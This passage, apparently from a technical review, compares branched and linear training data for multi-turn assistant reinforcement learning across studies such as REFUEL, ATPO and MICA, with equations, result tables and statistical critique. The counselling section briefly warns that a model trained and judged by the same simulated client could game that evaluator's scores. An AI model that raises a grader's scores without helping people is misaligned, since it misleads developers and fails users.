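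In a second experiment, a simulated car dealer tries to get the highest price from a customer. The results make it even harder to attribute MTPO's lead over multi-turn RLHF to cycles, because the researchers computed preferences from the sale prices, so a single score existed by design. Using models learned from those preferences, MTPO reached an average reward of 58.6 and RLHF reached 53.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the actual price reached 58.4. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model, which could also explain the classroom result without any cycles. The car-dealer experiment had no sibling baseline, so it doesn't help in choosing between trees and transcripts.

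### What the comparison leaves mixed together

The sibling baselines and MTPO differ in more than the shape of their data. In the baselines, a fixed model trained on labels from the original teacher evaluates each reply directly. MTPO's preference model is also fixed, but it evaluates only finished lessons, which the current teacher produces. MTPO's critic, which divides credit among the turns, keeps learning as the teacher changes. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

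Two further experiments would help separate them. One would continue sibling replies with the current teacher throughout training. The other would train on finished lessons without a critic, giving every turn the same credit. *RTPO* (2026) explains why that might work badly. By a given turn, two conversations from the same opening may have reached very different situations, so a good reply to an already angry student could be blamed for a bad lesson. The critic is meant to prevent this by estimating how well the lesson was going before the reply. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods that estimate a separate advantage for each turn and those that assign one number to the whole conversation. MTPO estimates an advantage for each turn, so its success is not evidence that one number is enough.

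*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the critic matters. Its agents write code or design web pages with a simulated partner over up to ten rounds. The method trains a critic by comparing whole recorded conversations, then uses it to reward each turn. This raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods. Linear transcripts can evidently support useful feedback on single turns. But the critic, unlike the agent, could see the reference solution, and such information is rarely available in ordinary conversation.

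### Results that point the other way

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) also looks for an equilibrium, but it compares siblings at every turn and found that this worked better than comparing whole conversations. The team trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on a set of multi-turn conversations, and a language model rated every reply from 1 to 10. The original model scored 6.22. In the whole-conversation version of DPO, the model held five conversations from each opening and learned from the best and the worst. It scored 6.36 after one round of training and 5.39 after three. A version that drew five siblings at each turn scored 6.43 and 6.44, and the best of the team's own methods reached 6.78.

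Wu and colleagues also repeated Shani and colleagues' comparison of two baselines. With siblings at each turn, judging the immediate replies scored 6.63 and judging the endings scored 6.46. They explain that successive questions in these conversations are often unrelated, so later replies only add noise to the judgement of an earlier one. Judging the endings did better on four of the thirteen kinds of task, most clearly on general reasoning (5.54 against 5.26), where the user and the assistant work through a problem together. The two methods were nearly equal on mathematical problems.

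The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement with the classroom study. A teacher's manner at the start affects how the student behaves for the rest of the lesson, and the judge rated the lesson as a whole. In the Mistral experiment, early replies often had little effect on later ones, and the final measure was an average over single replies, which suits a method that improves each reply separately.

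Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent*, trained assistants to recommend books, games and businesses to simulated users, and neither kind of data worked well. Methods that learned from whole conversations used 1,000 sampled conversations and improved the assistant only slightly. Methods that continued sibling replies to the end of the conversation used 2,500 and made the assistant worse, which the researchers think was probably due to randomness in the simulation.

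Feng and colleagues' own method used 500 conversations and no branches. The simulated user rated each reply and explained what was wrong with it, and another model rewrote the low-rated replies. They then used DPO to train the assistant on pairs of original and rewritten replies to the same history. This raised its win rate against a GPT-based assistant from 42–48% to 56–63%. Sibling pairs were therefore useful here once the better reply was a deliberate correction and its label did not depend on a simulated ending. The gain may owe as much to the rewriting model as to the pairing, since Feng and colleagues found that the assistant seldom produced good replies by itself.

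Tutoring researchers have also continued to use both designs. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trains a tutor by reinforcement learning in conversations with a simulated student working on a problem. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) instead ranks alternative tutor replies to the same history and trains on the pairs with DPO. The preferred replies follow good teaching practice and, according to a model of the student, make a correct next answer likely. Predicting only the student's next turn avoids the noise of simulating the rest of the conversation, but it could undervalue a hint that helps several turns later.

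## Two continuations of a shared history in REFUEL

In the classroom study, the sibling baselines learned from labels based on the original teacher's behaviour, and those labels became outdated as training changed the teacher. REFUEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoids this by having the current model produce new siblings and endings in every round of training. It also doesn't use a critic, the second network that MTPO uses to divide credit among turns.

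For each training example, REFUEL goes through five steps:

1. The current model talks with a simulated user for a set number of turns.
2. The trainer picks one of those turns at random and resets the conversation to the history before it.
3. The model writes a second reply to that history and continues the conversation to the same length as the first.
4. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
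5. Training adjusts the model's relative probabilities for the two replies at the fork to match the difference in scores.

Two continuations of a shared history form the smallest possible dialogue tree, with one fork and two endings. A five-turn conversation requires eight assistant replies on average, five for the first path and one to five for the second, depending on where the paths split. Two separate five-turn conversations would require ten.

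### Why the difference in scores is a fair target

Write π_old for the model that held the conversations. Q(h,a) is again the expected final score if the assistant gives reply a to history h and then continues as π_old. Among new models that stay close to π_old, the best one is

π_new(a|h) = π_old(a|h) · e^(η·Q(h,a)) / Z(h),

where a larger η allows a larger change. This is the formula behind DPO, with the expected final score in place of the reward for one reply and the current model in place of the starting one. Solving for Q gives

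Q(h,a) = (1/η) log[π_new(a|h)/π_old(a|h)] + (1/η) log Z(h).

As in DPO, Z(h) depends on the history alone, so subtracting the same equation for a sibling reply b removes it:

Q(h,a) − Q(h,b) = (1/η) ( log[π_new(a|h)/π_old(a|h)] − log[π_new(b|h)/π_old(b|h)] ).

The right-hand side needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the replies. The left-hand side is unknown, but the two finished conversations provide an estimate. Call their final scores R_a and R_b. Because π_old and the same simulated user completed both, R_a is Q(h,a) on average and R_b is Q(h,b) on average. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

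average of (R_a − R_b) = Q(h,a) − Q(h,b).

The difference in scores is thus an unbiased estimate of the difference in value. REFUEL trains the new model π by minimising the average of

[ (1/η) ( log[π(a|h)/π_old(a|h)] − log[π(b|h)/π_old(b|h)] ) − (R_a − R_b) ]².

The mean of the targets minimizes the average squared error, so with enough data the noise in individual conversations averages out.

In the example of the crashing script, asking for the error message led to success 70% of the time and guessing a fix did so 40% of the time. If a conversation forks into a question and a guess, the question's score minus the guess's score is +1 in 42% of cases, −1 in 12% and 0 in the rest. These differences average 0.30, the true difference in success rates, though no single pair can show it. With η = 1, fitting this average multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.30, which raises the share of conversations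 that begin with a question from 20% to 25%. DPO would use only the sign of each difference, so it would treat narrow and large wins the same.

Gao and colleagues note that earlier methods without this subtraction either assumed that Z(h) was roughly constant or trained another network to predict it. They also prove that differences can be easier to learn than scores. In their example, two replies both always score 1, but a very simple model can only give them scores of equal size and opposite sign. The model can't score both replies correctly, but it can predict their difference of 0 by giving both a score of 0.

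### Covariate shift and coverage

Training on recorded conversations causes covariate shift on the assistant's side, because in use the model writes its fifth reply after four of its own, which may contain mistakes that the recordings don't.

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, had already described the problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) covers tasks such as steering a car in a racing game. A program that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters may make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one error can take it into situations the expert never faced, where it has not learned what to do and may keep making errors. If ε is 1% and T is 10, the bound is 1 mistake, compared with 0.1 if each error had no effect on later ones.

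DAgger lets the program act, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the program reached, adds these answers to the data and trains again. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when the expert can quickly repair any mistake, but it may be as large as T if one mistake can spoil everything that follows, and then the guarantee is no better than before.

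REFUEL likewise trains on situations that the learner has reached, but it uses the final score instead of an expert's answer. Its performance guarantee compares the trained model with any other policy π* that the training conversations cover. In every round, two ratios have to stay below some constants:

(how often π* reaches history h) / (how often the current model reaches h) ≤ C₁

(probability that π* gives reply a to h) / (probability that the current model does) ≤ C₂.

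After N rounds, at least one of the models produced along the way then falls short of π* by at most an amount of the order of

H/√N + H·√(C₁·C₂·δ),

where H is the number of turns and δ is the average squared error in predicting differences in Q.

C₁ can grow multiplicatively with each turn, as in the coverage condition for learning from outcomes. If π* is twice as likely as the current model to give each of five replies, the second term grows by a factor of √32 (about 5.7). Training on the model's own conversations keeps the histories relevant, but the model can't learn a strategy it almost never tries. The guarantee also barely applies to the experiments, because they used at most two large rounds or a single pass through the data, and they started from a trained assistant, whereas the proof starts from a random policy.

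### Whose history to use and where to branch

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on problems from UltraInteract. The larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user by predicting the user's next question. An existing reward model scored the generated training conversations, which had one to five turns. For the test, each trained model held five-turn conversations starting from 500 prompts. GPT-4 compared these at every turn with the original Llama-3-8B's conversations, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

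Several comparison methods use REBEL, the team's earlier single-turn method, which fits the same kind of equation to the scores of sibling replies. Together with REFUEL, they form a two-by-two comparison in which the model being trained always writes both replies at the fork. The table gives the average win rate over the five turns.

| Source of the history | Fork at the last turn | Fork at any turn |
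|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The current model's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Using the model's own histories raises the win rate by 2.7 points in the first column and 2.5 in the second. Allowing forks at any turn adds 2.7 points with recorded histories and 2.4 with the model's own, so the two effects are roughly additive.

Since training conversations differ in length, forks at the last turn also occur at every position from the first to the fifth. The main difference between the columns is whether the conversation can continue after the fork. The score after a last-turn fork can reflect only the new reply, while the score after an earlier fork also reflects how the user and the model continue. Even in REFUEL, about 46% of forks fall on the last turn.

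A win rate from 500 conversations has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The average over five turns has a standard error between 1.0 points, if the judgements at different turns are independent, and 2.2, if they always agree. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.4 to 3.2 points, or less if both methods tend to succeed on the same prompts. A gap of 2.5 points could therefore easily be due to chance. The 5.1-point gap between REFUEL and last-turn forks from recorded histories is 1.6 to 3.6 standard errors, which makes it more convincing.

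The effects were in the same direction for two other algorithms, DPO and RLOO. With forks only at the last turn, using the model's own histories instead of recorded ones raised the average by 2.0 points for DPO and 3.7 for RLOO, which compares each reply's score with its sibling's. With recorded histories, allowing forks at any turn raised the average by 1.1 points for DPO and 5.9 for RLOO. Gao and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

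The averages hide a large difference between the first turn and the later ones.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded histories, last turn | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| Recorded histories, any turn | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| Own histories, last turn | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REFUEL | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
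| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

REFUEL is weaker on the first turn than both methods that use recorded histories, and stronger on every later one. One would expect this from covariate shift, because no assistant replies precede the first turn. But the training conversations also differed in length. About 54% of the recorded conversations had a single turn and 3% had five, while each length from one to five turns made up about 20% of the generated ones. Models trained on recorded histories were therefore trained more on opening replies and less on late ones, which could produce the same pattern even if using histories the model didn't generate does no harm.

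To adjust for this, Gao and colleagues weighted each method's win rates by the lengths of its own training conversations. The averages for the first four rows of the table become 55.6%, 55.9%, 54.2% and 56.6%, so REFUEL still leads, but only by 0.7 points. Weighting all four by the lengths of the recorded conversations gives 55.6%, 55.9%, 54.1% and 55.5%, and REFUEL loses its lead. On this evidence, REFUEL is worth the effort mainly for assistants whose conversations often go beyond two turns. Generating conversations of the same lengths as the recorded ones would distinguish between the two explanations. The methods also used different values of η, with 1,000 for the REBEL versions and 100 and then 10 for the two rounds of REFUEL.

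Gao and colleagues emphasise that the REFUEL model did better in long conversations than Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times its size. The REFUEL model led by 4.2 points at the fourth turn and 3.2 at the fifth, but each lead was only about one standard error.

Many of the prompts have definite answers, but neither the reward model nor GPT-4 had to check replies against an answer key. One published conversation asks for the smallest number of square tiles that will cover a floor of 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. Gao and colleagues use it to show that the REFUEL model gives concise follow-ups while the others repeat their calculations. But the REFUEL model converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm, first answers 933 tiles and finishes with 74. The largest tile that fits without cutting is 7 cm wide, so the correct answer is 13,431, which none of the models shown reached. Higher win rates in later turns may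 partly reflect a preference for shorter replies that don't repeat earlier work.

Every model that Gao and colleagues trained learned from sibling replies, so the experiment gives evidence about where to branch and whose history to branch from, but it can't show whether branching is better than learning from whole transcripts. They left out PPO, which could have learned from single transcripts with a critic, because the critic takes too much memory. Learning from siblings also didn't always improve the model. When both the histories and the replies came from recordings, all three algorithms made the model worse than it had been at the start, with average win rates of 46% to 47%.

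### When the user's questions are fixed

A second experiment used recorded user messages instead of a simulated user. The messages came from UltraInteract or from Anthropic's data, where people had written them, and appeared in their original order whatever the assistant said. The user therefore never answered the assistant's clarifying questions. Looking ahead could help only through the effect of one assistant reply on later ones.

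The researchers trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B and used a different reward model. GPT-4 compared whole conversations with those of the original model, again on 500 test examples. These are the results for the same four designs:

| Dataset | Recorded histories, last turn | Recorded histories, any turn | Own histories, last turn | REFUEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 79.6% | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
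| UltraInteract | 70.4% | 34.4% | 73.4% | 79.6% |

REFUEL did best on both datasets. Its lead over the next method was about one standard error on Anthropic's data and more than two on UltraInteract. Forking the conversation at any turn helped only when the model also generated the history.

On UltraInteract, training on forks at any turn of a recorded conversation made the model much worse than it was before training. Performance also collapsed with RLOO, to 33.3%, so the cause is probably not one unlucky run. The reward model's scores fell too, which rules out a quirk of GPT-4's judgement.

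Gao and colleagues do not explain the collapse, and covariate shift alone is unlikely to explain it. Last-turn forks used the same recorded histories and reached 70.4%. About 59% of the UltraInteract conversations in this experiment had only one turn. If the forks were spread evenly over the turns of each conversation, as the method specifies, about 76% of them came at the first turn. The history there is just the opening message, so recorded and self-generated histories are identical. For covariate shift to explain the collapse, the remaining quarter of the training examples would have to have caused all of it.

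The fixed user messages may have contributed to the collapse. In UltraInteract, later user messages often criticise a particular wrong attempt, so they no longer fit once the model has written something else. In one published example, the user objects to an assumption of three hours that the model never made, and the model apologises anyway. But REFUEL trained on the same kind of mismatched messages and reached 79.6%. Until someone reproduces the collapse and finds its cause, the 45-point gap is not a sound measure of what a model gains from training on its own histories.

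### When recorded histories are good enough

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) repeated the comparison of recorded and self-generated histories with a model of 4 billion parameters. Using self-generated histories raised the model's accuracy in conversations about mathematics from 85.0% to 89.3%. But self-generated conversations can replace a mismatch on the assistant's side with one on the user's side. In document editing, the model's score for matching the target text fell from 33.8 to 26.1, and recovered to 34.6 only after the researchers trained the simulated user to behave more realistically.

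They also extend the older analysis of imitation to dialogue. For a conversation of H turns, the expected total score of the trained model differs from that of the model behind the recordings by at most

R_max · [ Hε₀ + (H−1)ε₁ + … + ε_(H−1) ],

where R_max is the largest possible reward per turn and each ε measures how much the two models' replies differ at that turn. If the differences are similar at every turn, the bound grows with the square of H. Wang and colleagues treat this as proof that errors compound quadratically. But it is only an upper limit, and it applies to improvements as much as to losses. As Ross and colleagues point out, quadratic growth does occur in some constructed problems, so the danger is real, but only experiments can show how large it is in dialogue.

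In programming, the simplest design, last-turn forks from recorded histories, can be enough. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded attempts at coding problems over up to three turns, cut the recordings off at each turn, had the model in training write only the next program, and scored that program immediately. Training with this design raised the share of problems solved on a standard coding test by up to 9.0 percentage points for one 8-billion-parameter model and 6.2 for another, and matched two methods that generate whole multi-turn attempts throughout training.

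Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a programmer can replace a bad program with a good one on the next turn, so u is small in the imitation analysis. They also show that training on recorded histories is a good approximation if the model stays close to the one that produced them. Some conversations also allow such recovery, since an assistant can usually correct a factual slip when the user points it out. But no later reply can repair a wrong guess that makes the user leave.

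*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids playing out sibling replies. It collects complete interactions from a fixed model and trains a new model to imitate them, with weights that depend on their final results. This matched or exceeded multi-turn reinforcement learning while training as efficiently as ordinary imitation.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that real users can't be reset to an earlier point in a conversation. A company can, however, repeatedly deploy its model, log the conversations and retrain it. In each round, a network is trained on the logged transcripts to estimate Q(h,a), the final result predicted from a history and the assistant's next reply. For GRPO, the model then writes several sibling replies to a logged history, and the network scores them without continuing any of them. If the new model's replies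 are at least as good on average as the old model's at every history, according to the true Q, its whole conversations are provably at least as good too. In six simulated negotiation tasks, the method did better than both single-turn and multi-turn baselines.

The approach avoids the second continuation but loses REFUEL's unbiased estimates. As with PPO's value network in mathematics, the learned network's errors may not average out, especially for replies that were rare in its training data. Jiang and colleagues warn that if the deployed model nearly always answers a given history the same way, the logs contain little information about the alternatives. They suggest varying the assistant's tone, length and other traits while collecting data. The logs then come from a different policy than the one under evaluation, so the estimates need a further correction.

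## Branched training for medical interviews and counselling

The REFUEL experiments left open whether branching works better than learning from whole transcripts. Medical interviews allow a direct test because each answer changes which question is worth asking next, and a grader can compare the final diagnosis with the correct one. In *Conversation Forests*, Savage trained the same models on branched and linear interviews and compared the resulting diagnoses.

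### Two questions to a simulated patient

The cases came from MedQA, a collection of questions from US medical board exams. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a one-line introduction, a list of clinical facts and a correct diagnosis. The model in training played the doctor and asked a simulated patient two questions of at most 20 tokens each. GPT-4o then read the interview and made a diagnosis. A separate copy of GPT-4o gave that diagnosis 1 point if it was right, 0.5 if it was partly right or related, and 0 if it was wrong. Because the doctor model didn't make the diagnosis, its score depended on the information its questions drew out.

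In branched training, the doctor model wrote four first questions for each case, and four second questions after the patient's answer to each. This gave 16 endings per case. A first question's score was the average score of its four endings, and each second question was compared only with the other three written after the same answer. Suppose the endings after one first question score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and those after another score 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are 0.75 and 0.125, so a second question that led to a score of 0.5 is below average in the first group but above average in the second.

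In linear training, the model held ten separate interviews per case, and both questions in an interview received that interview's score. A second question that led to a score of 0.5 therefore earned the same credit whichever opening question it followed. The table shows the share of available points each model earned on new cases.

| Model | Before training | Linear training | Branched training |
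|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 45.4% | 49.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 45.5% | 36.2% | 48.8% |

Branched training improved Llama by 4.1 points and Ministral by 3.3. Linear training left Llama unchanged and lowered Ministral by 9.3 points. That fall is unexpected, because a model that learns from its own scored interviews should improve at least slightly, or stay level if the scores are too noisy to learn from. It suggests that the training was unstable or the settings were unsuitable. Savage tried two common remedies, imitation training beforehand and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but neither raised accuracy. The 12.6-point gap between the branched and linear Ministral models is therefore mostly due to the fall under linear training, and the gains over the starting models are a better guide to what branching achieved.

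Those gains are small enough for chance to matter. Savage reports no error bars or repeated training runs. With 1,000 test cases, each accuracy would have a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Llama's 3.8-point advantage from branching would then be about 1.7 standard errors of the difference, or somewhat more because both versions of Llama answered the same cases. Repeating the training could also have produced a different result. Llama and the other model improved by similar amounts, which is mildly reassuring.

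The two Llama models also generated different kinds of questions. Three medical professionals rated the questions in 100 test interviews from 1 (needs an answer of several sentences) to 5 (needs only yes or no). The average rating was 2.7 after branched training and 3.1 after linear training (p = 0.04). The phrase "have you noticed any other" appeared nine times in the branched model's questions and three times in the linear model's. The linear model more often generated questions about how long a symptom had lasted.

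Savage concludes that branching taught the model the value of open questions. This is plausible because an open first question can improve what the doctor asks next. But the raters did not score the original model's questions, so linear training may instead have made the questions narrower. Open questions are also an obvious strategy for a doctor limited to two questions, and a simulated patient with a list of relevant facts may answer them more usefully than a real patient would.

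### Equal numbers of replies or equal numbers of endings

Savage matched branched and linear training by the number of questions the doctor model wrote, 20 per case, so the two had different numbers of scored endings. Matching by endings instead would have given linear training six more interviews.

| Per case | Branched | Linear, as tested | Linear, matched by endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First questions | 4 | 10 | 16 |
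| Second questions | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Questions in total | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Scored endings | 16 | 10 | 16 |

The fair comparison depends on the developer's main expense. Each ending needed two calls to GPT-4o, one for the diagnosis and one for the grade, so branched training used 32 calls per case and linear training used 20. The branched model therefore had a 60% larger budget if the developer pays mainly for grading, but about the same budget if the main expense is running the doctor model.

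The extra endings also affect which cases the model learns from. Savage skipped cases whose scores varied too little, such as those where every interview failed. On a hard case where one interview in ten succeeds, ten independent interviews all fail 35% of the time, and 16 all fail 19% of the time. The real difference is smaller because endings that share a first question tend to succeed or fail together. Branched training could still probably use more of the hard cases, which would help even if comparing siblings did not.

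Linear training is more likely to find a good opening question because it samples more of them. If the model asks a particularly useful opening question one time in ten, ten attempts have a 65% chance of including it, and four attempts have a 34% chance. Branching makes up for this by measuring each opening more precisely.

The two ways of matching differ more in longer conversations. With four branches at each of five turns, a tree contains 1,364 replies and 1,024 endings. The same number of replies would make 272 complete linear conversations, while 1,024 linear conversations would need 5,120 replies. An experiment with longer interviews would therefore have to report both comparisons, because the choice between them could decide the result. Savage expects the advantage of branching to grow with length.

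### Judging a reply by the next few messages

A trainer can avoid exponential growth by continuing each sibling for only a few messages and then keeping just one. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) applied this to motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that helps people explore their mixed feelings about a change such as giving up smoking. At each turn, the counsellor model writes several replies, and a simulated conversation continues from each one for K messages. An evaluator scores the branches, and the replies with the highest and lowest scores become a DPO pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. The trainer then discards the simulated messages and continues the conversation from the best reply.

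With K = 0, the evaluator sees only the reply, as in ordinary single-path comparisons. With K = 5, it also sees three messages from the client and two from the counsellor. For three siblings, the counsellor model then writes nine replies per turn instead of three. This number is the same at every turn, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. In effect, the evaluator's score after K messages approximates Q(h,a), the expected final score. A small K can miss effects that appear later, while a large K makes the score depend more on chance events.

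Baruch and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for seven rounds with look-ahead and seven rounds without it. GPT-3.5 played 96 clients with different problems and levels of cooperation, and after each conversation it answered questionnaires on satisfaction and on the relationship with the counsellor. The average score was 3.45 before training. The best model without look-ahead, from the fourth round, scored 3.78, and the best model with look-ahead, from the seventh, scored 3.98. Both were significantly better than the original model, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.08). On the relationship questionnaire alone, the improvement from look-ahead was significant (p = 0.03).

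The comparison of the best rounds omits that the models with look-ahead scored higher in all seven rounds, and that those without it had fallen back to 3.57 by the last round. The gap in that round was 0.42, or about four standard errors based on the variation between clients. However, each setting was trained only once, and the rounds are not independent because each starts from the previous model. Look-ahead may have made training more stable, but repeated runs would be needed to distinguish this from chance.

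It is also unclear whether the higher scores reflect better counselling. GPT-3.5 was the client and the evaluator in both training and testing, so the model could learn to raise GPT-3.5's scores in ways that wouldn't help people. Several questionnaire items encourage this, including whether the counsellor "let me know when it was happy or sad" and whether it shared its feelings, neither of which is the purpose of motivational interviewing. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge the danger and report that the evaluator's scores correlated moderately with people's assessments.

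Every conversation continues from the best reply, so the later histories are better than those the model would create alone. The same is true of Anthropic's helpfulness data. Look-ahead improves the judgement of each reply but does not correct for this selection effect.

### Branching where the outcome is uncertain

In *ATPO*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026) kept a real tree but let it branch only where branching seemed informative. Their method, Adaptive Tree Policy Optimization, trains a medical assistant to answer multiple-choice questions about a patient. The assistant starts with incomplete information and has up to eight turns, including the final answer. A simulated patient answers from a fixed list of facts and refuses questions the list doesn't cover. The assistant earns 3 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and loses a point for breaking the format.

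For each history h that the tree reaches, the assistant writes four candidate replies, and the patient responds to each question. A critic then predicts the value V of each new history. Each candidate gets the estimate

Q̂(h,a) = immediate reward + V(history after a and the patient's response).

ATPO combines two measures of uncertainty:

U₁ = | V(h) − average of the four Q̂ |

U₂ = variance of the four Q̂

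U = 0.3·U₁ + 0.7·U₂.

U₁ is large when the critic's prediction for the current history disagrees with its predictions one turn later. U₂ is large when the candidates lead to very different prospects. Suppose the critic gives the current history a value of 1.5, and the four candidates lead to 0.3, 0.9, 2.4 and 2.4. Their average is also 1.5, so U₁ is 0, but U₂ is about 0.86, and it matters which question the assistant asks. If all four led to 2.5, U₁ would be 1 and U₂ would be 0. The critic would have been too pessimistic, but any of the questions would do. (The algorithm also rescales the variance using earlier samples, so that one threshold can serve throughout training.)

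If U exceeds the threshold, all four branches continue. Otherwise the algorithm usually keeps one branch, chosen at random, but about one time in ten it keeps all four. The tree stops branching once it has 128 open ends, and each then continues to a final answer. Like the random pruning in MultiTalk, choosing the surviving branch at random avoids filling the later histories with unusually good replies.

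After the conversations finish, the algorithm works backwards from the endings and averages the results at each fork. These averages are the targets from which the critic learns. The advantage of a reply comes from the critic,

A(h,a) = immediate reward + V(next history) − V(h),

because a history with only one surviving branch has no siblings to compare. Branching in ATPO therefore mainly serves to collect varied conversations and train a better critic. The update of the assistant itself is similar to PPO.

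ATPO cuts the tree into separate paths from the opening to each ending, so an early question with 40 endings below it appears in 40 training conversations. To correct for this, ATPO divides the question's weight by the number of times it appears. When Cao and colleagues left out this step, the assistant's replies became increasingly random. When they reduced the weight of shared histories in the critic's training as well, the critic became unreliable and the assistant answered at once instead of asking questions. The critic needs these histories because they have the most endings below them and so the most reliable averages.

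The experiments started from three sizes of the Qwen3 model that had already learned to ask questions by imitation. These are the accuracies for the largest, with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | MedicalExam | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.9% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| PPO, one value per turn | 59.1% | 57.8% | 52.0% |
| GRPO, linear conversations | 60.9% | 57.9% | 51.1% |
| Full tree, two branches per turn | 65.3% | 61.8% | 54.7% |
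| ATPO | 65.9% | 64.1% | 53.7% |

The full tree beat GRPO in all nine combinations of model size and test, by an average of 2.4 points. ATPO beat the full tree in seven of the nine, by an average of 1.1 points. So most of ATPO's improvement over GRPO came with branching itself, and less came from choosing where to branch. GRPO also improved on imitation in all nine cases, which makes it less likely that Ministral's collapse in Savage's experiment reflects a general weakness of linear training.

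Cao and colleagues report averages over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.4 and 1.3 points for these models on MedQA. They also report standard deviations for untrained models, so the runs may be repeated tests rather than repeated training. MedQA is the most informative of the three tests, with 1,268 cases compared with only 150 in MedicalExam.

The budgets again differ if one counts endings. GRPO used 32 conversations per case, ATPO up to 128, and a full tree with two branches over eight turns could have up to 256. Cao and colleagues instead measured how long each method took to reach PPO's best accuracy, which is a more practical comparison than matching the number of replies or endings. ATPO needed 2.2 hours, PPO 3.0, the full tree 3.2 and GRPO 4.9, so both kinds of tree were faster than GRPO.

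PPO, which also learned from linear conversations, was slightly faster than the full tree up to that point but then stopped improving. Early in training, a critic can evidently replace much of what a full tree provides. With the largest model, ATPO scored 6.3 points higher than PPO on MedQA. This gap is some of the best evidence in this field for branching, because both methods use a critic that estimates the value of each turn. They still differ in how the critic learns and how the algorithm weights shared turns, so not all of the gap is due to the extra branches.

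Imitating more conversations did not produce similar gains. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro play out conversations for all 14,256 training cases and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on those that ended correctly. Its accuracy on MedQA was 53.3% with GPT-4o's conversations and 51.5% with Gemini's, no better than after the original imitation training on 1,269 conversations. The model apparently learned the format of an interview from good transcripts, but not which questions to ask.

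The trained assistants did almost as well when a larger model from another company, Llama-3.3-70B, played the patient. On MedQA, the largest assistant scored 63.9%, compared with 64.1% with the original simulated patient. But the new patient used the same lists of facts, so the test gives little evidence of how the assistants would do with real patients, who may misunderstand a question or leave something out.

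Later methods have changed where and how much to branch. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* that uncertainty does not show whether a conversation is making progress, so they branch from the most promising histories instead. *PCQC* (2026), another method for medical interviews, uses only four complete consultations per case, plus four candidate replies at each history it trains on.

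### Feedback on every turn without branches

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the tree nor the critic. It trains models for emotional support in conversations of up to 30 turns. At 30 turns, a full tree with two branches per turn would have over a billion endings. This is a good reason to avoid a full tree, but it doesn't rule out a single fork, as in REFUEL.

Multi-granularity Intertemporal Credit Assignment (MICA) instead relies on a score for every turn. It uses a simulated user whose needs have three dimensions: being understood, receiving emotional comfort and getting help to move forward. Three numbers, x, y and z, represent what the user still needs, and all are zero when the user is satisfied. After each reply, a language model judges how far the reply moved the user in each dimension. The remaining distance is

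φ = √(x² + y² + z²),

and the immediate reward for turn t is the reduction in that distance,

rₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ.

As with steps in mathematics, using the change removes much of the influence of earlier turns. To account for later effects, the method adds up the rewards from turn t to the end, with each further turn counting 5% less:

Rₜ = rₜ + 0.95·rₜ₊₁ + 0.95²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The model holds four separate conversations from each opening. The final advantage of a reply is the average of two comparisons:

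Aₜ = ½·(Rₜ − mean of R at turn t) / (standard deviation of R at turn t) + ½·(rₜ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r).

The first part compares a reply's later results with those of replies at the same turn in the other three conversations. The second part compares the reply's immediate effect with that of every reply in all four conversations.

Replies at the same turn don't share a history, so the first comparison can mislead. If one user is at distance 10 after four turns and another is at distance 40, and both conversations end at distance 5, the later rewards add up to 5 in the first conversation and 35 in the second, ignoring the 5% discount. The fifth reply in the second conversation gets far more credit, mainly because its user had further to go. Such errors largely cancel over many conversations, because they don't depend on how good the fifth reply was, but with only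 four conversations at a time they add noise. Comparing the reply with a sibling that shares its history, or using a good critic, would remove much of this noise.

Zhang and colleagues compared MICA with two versions of REINFORCE++, which, like MICA, has no critic. One version scored each whole conversation by summing the same turn rewards, and the other used only the immediate reward for each turn. All methods used the same number of conversations. The table gives average scores over three runs on EMPA, a test with 30 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the user and judges the replies.

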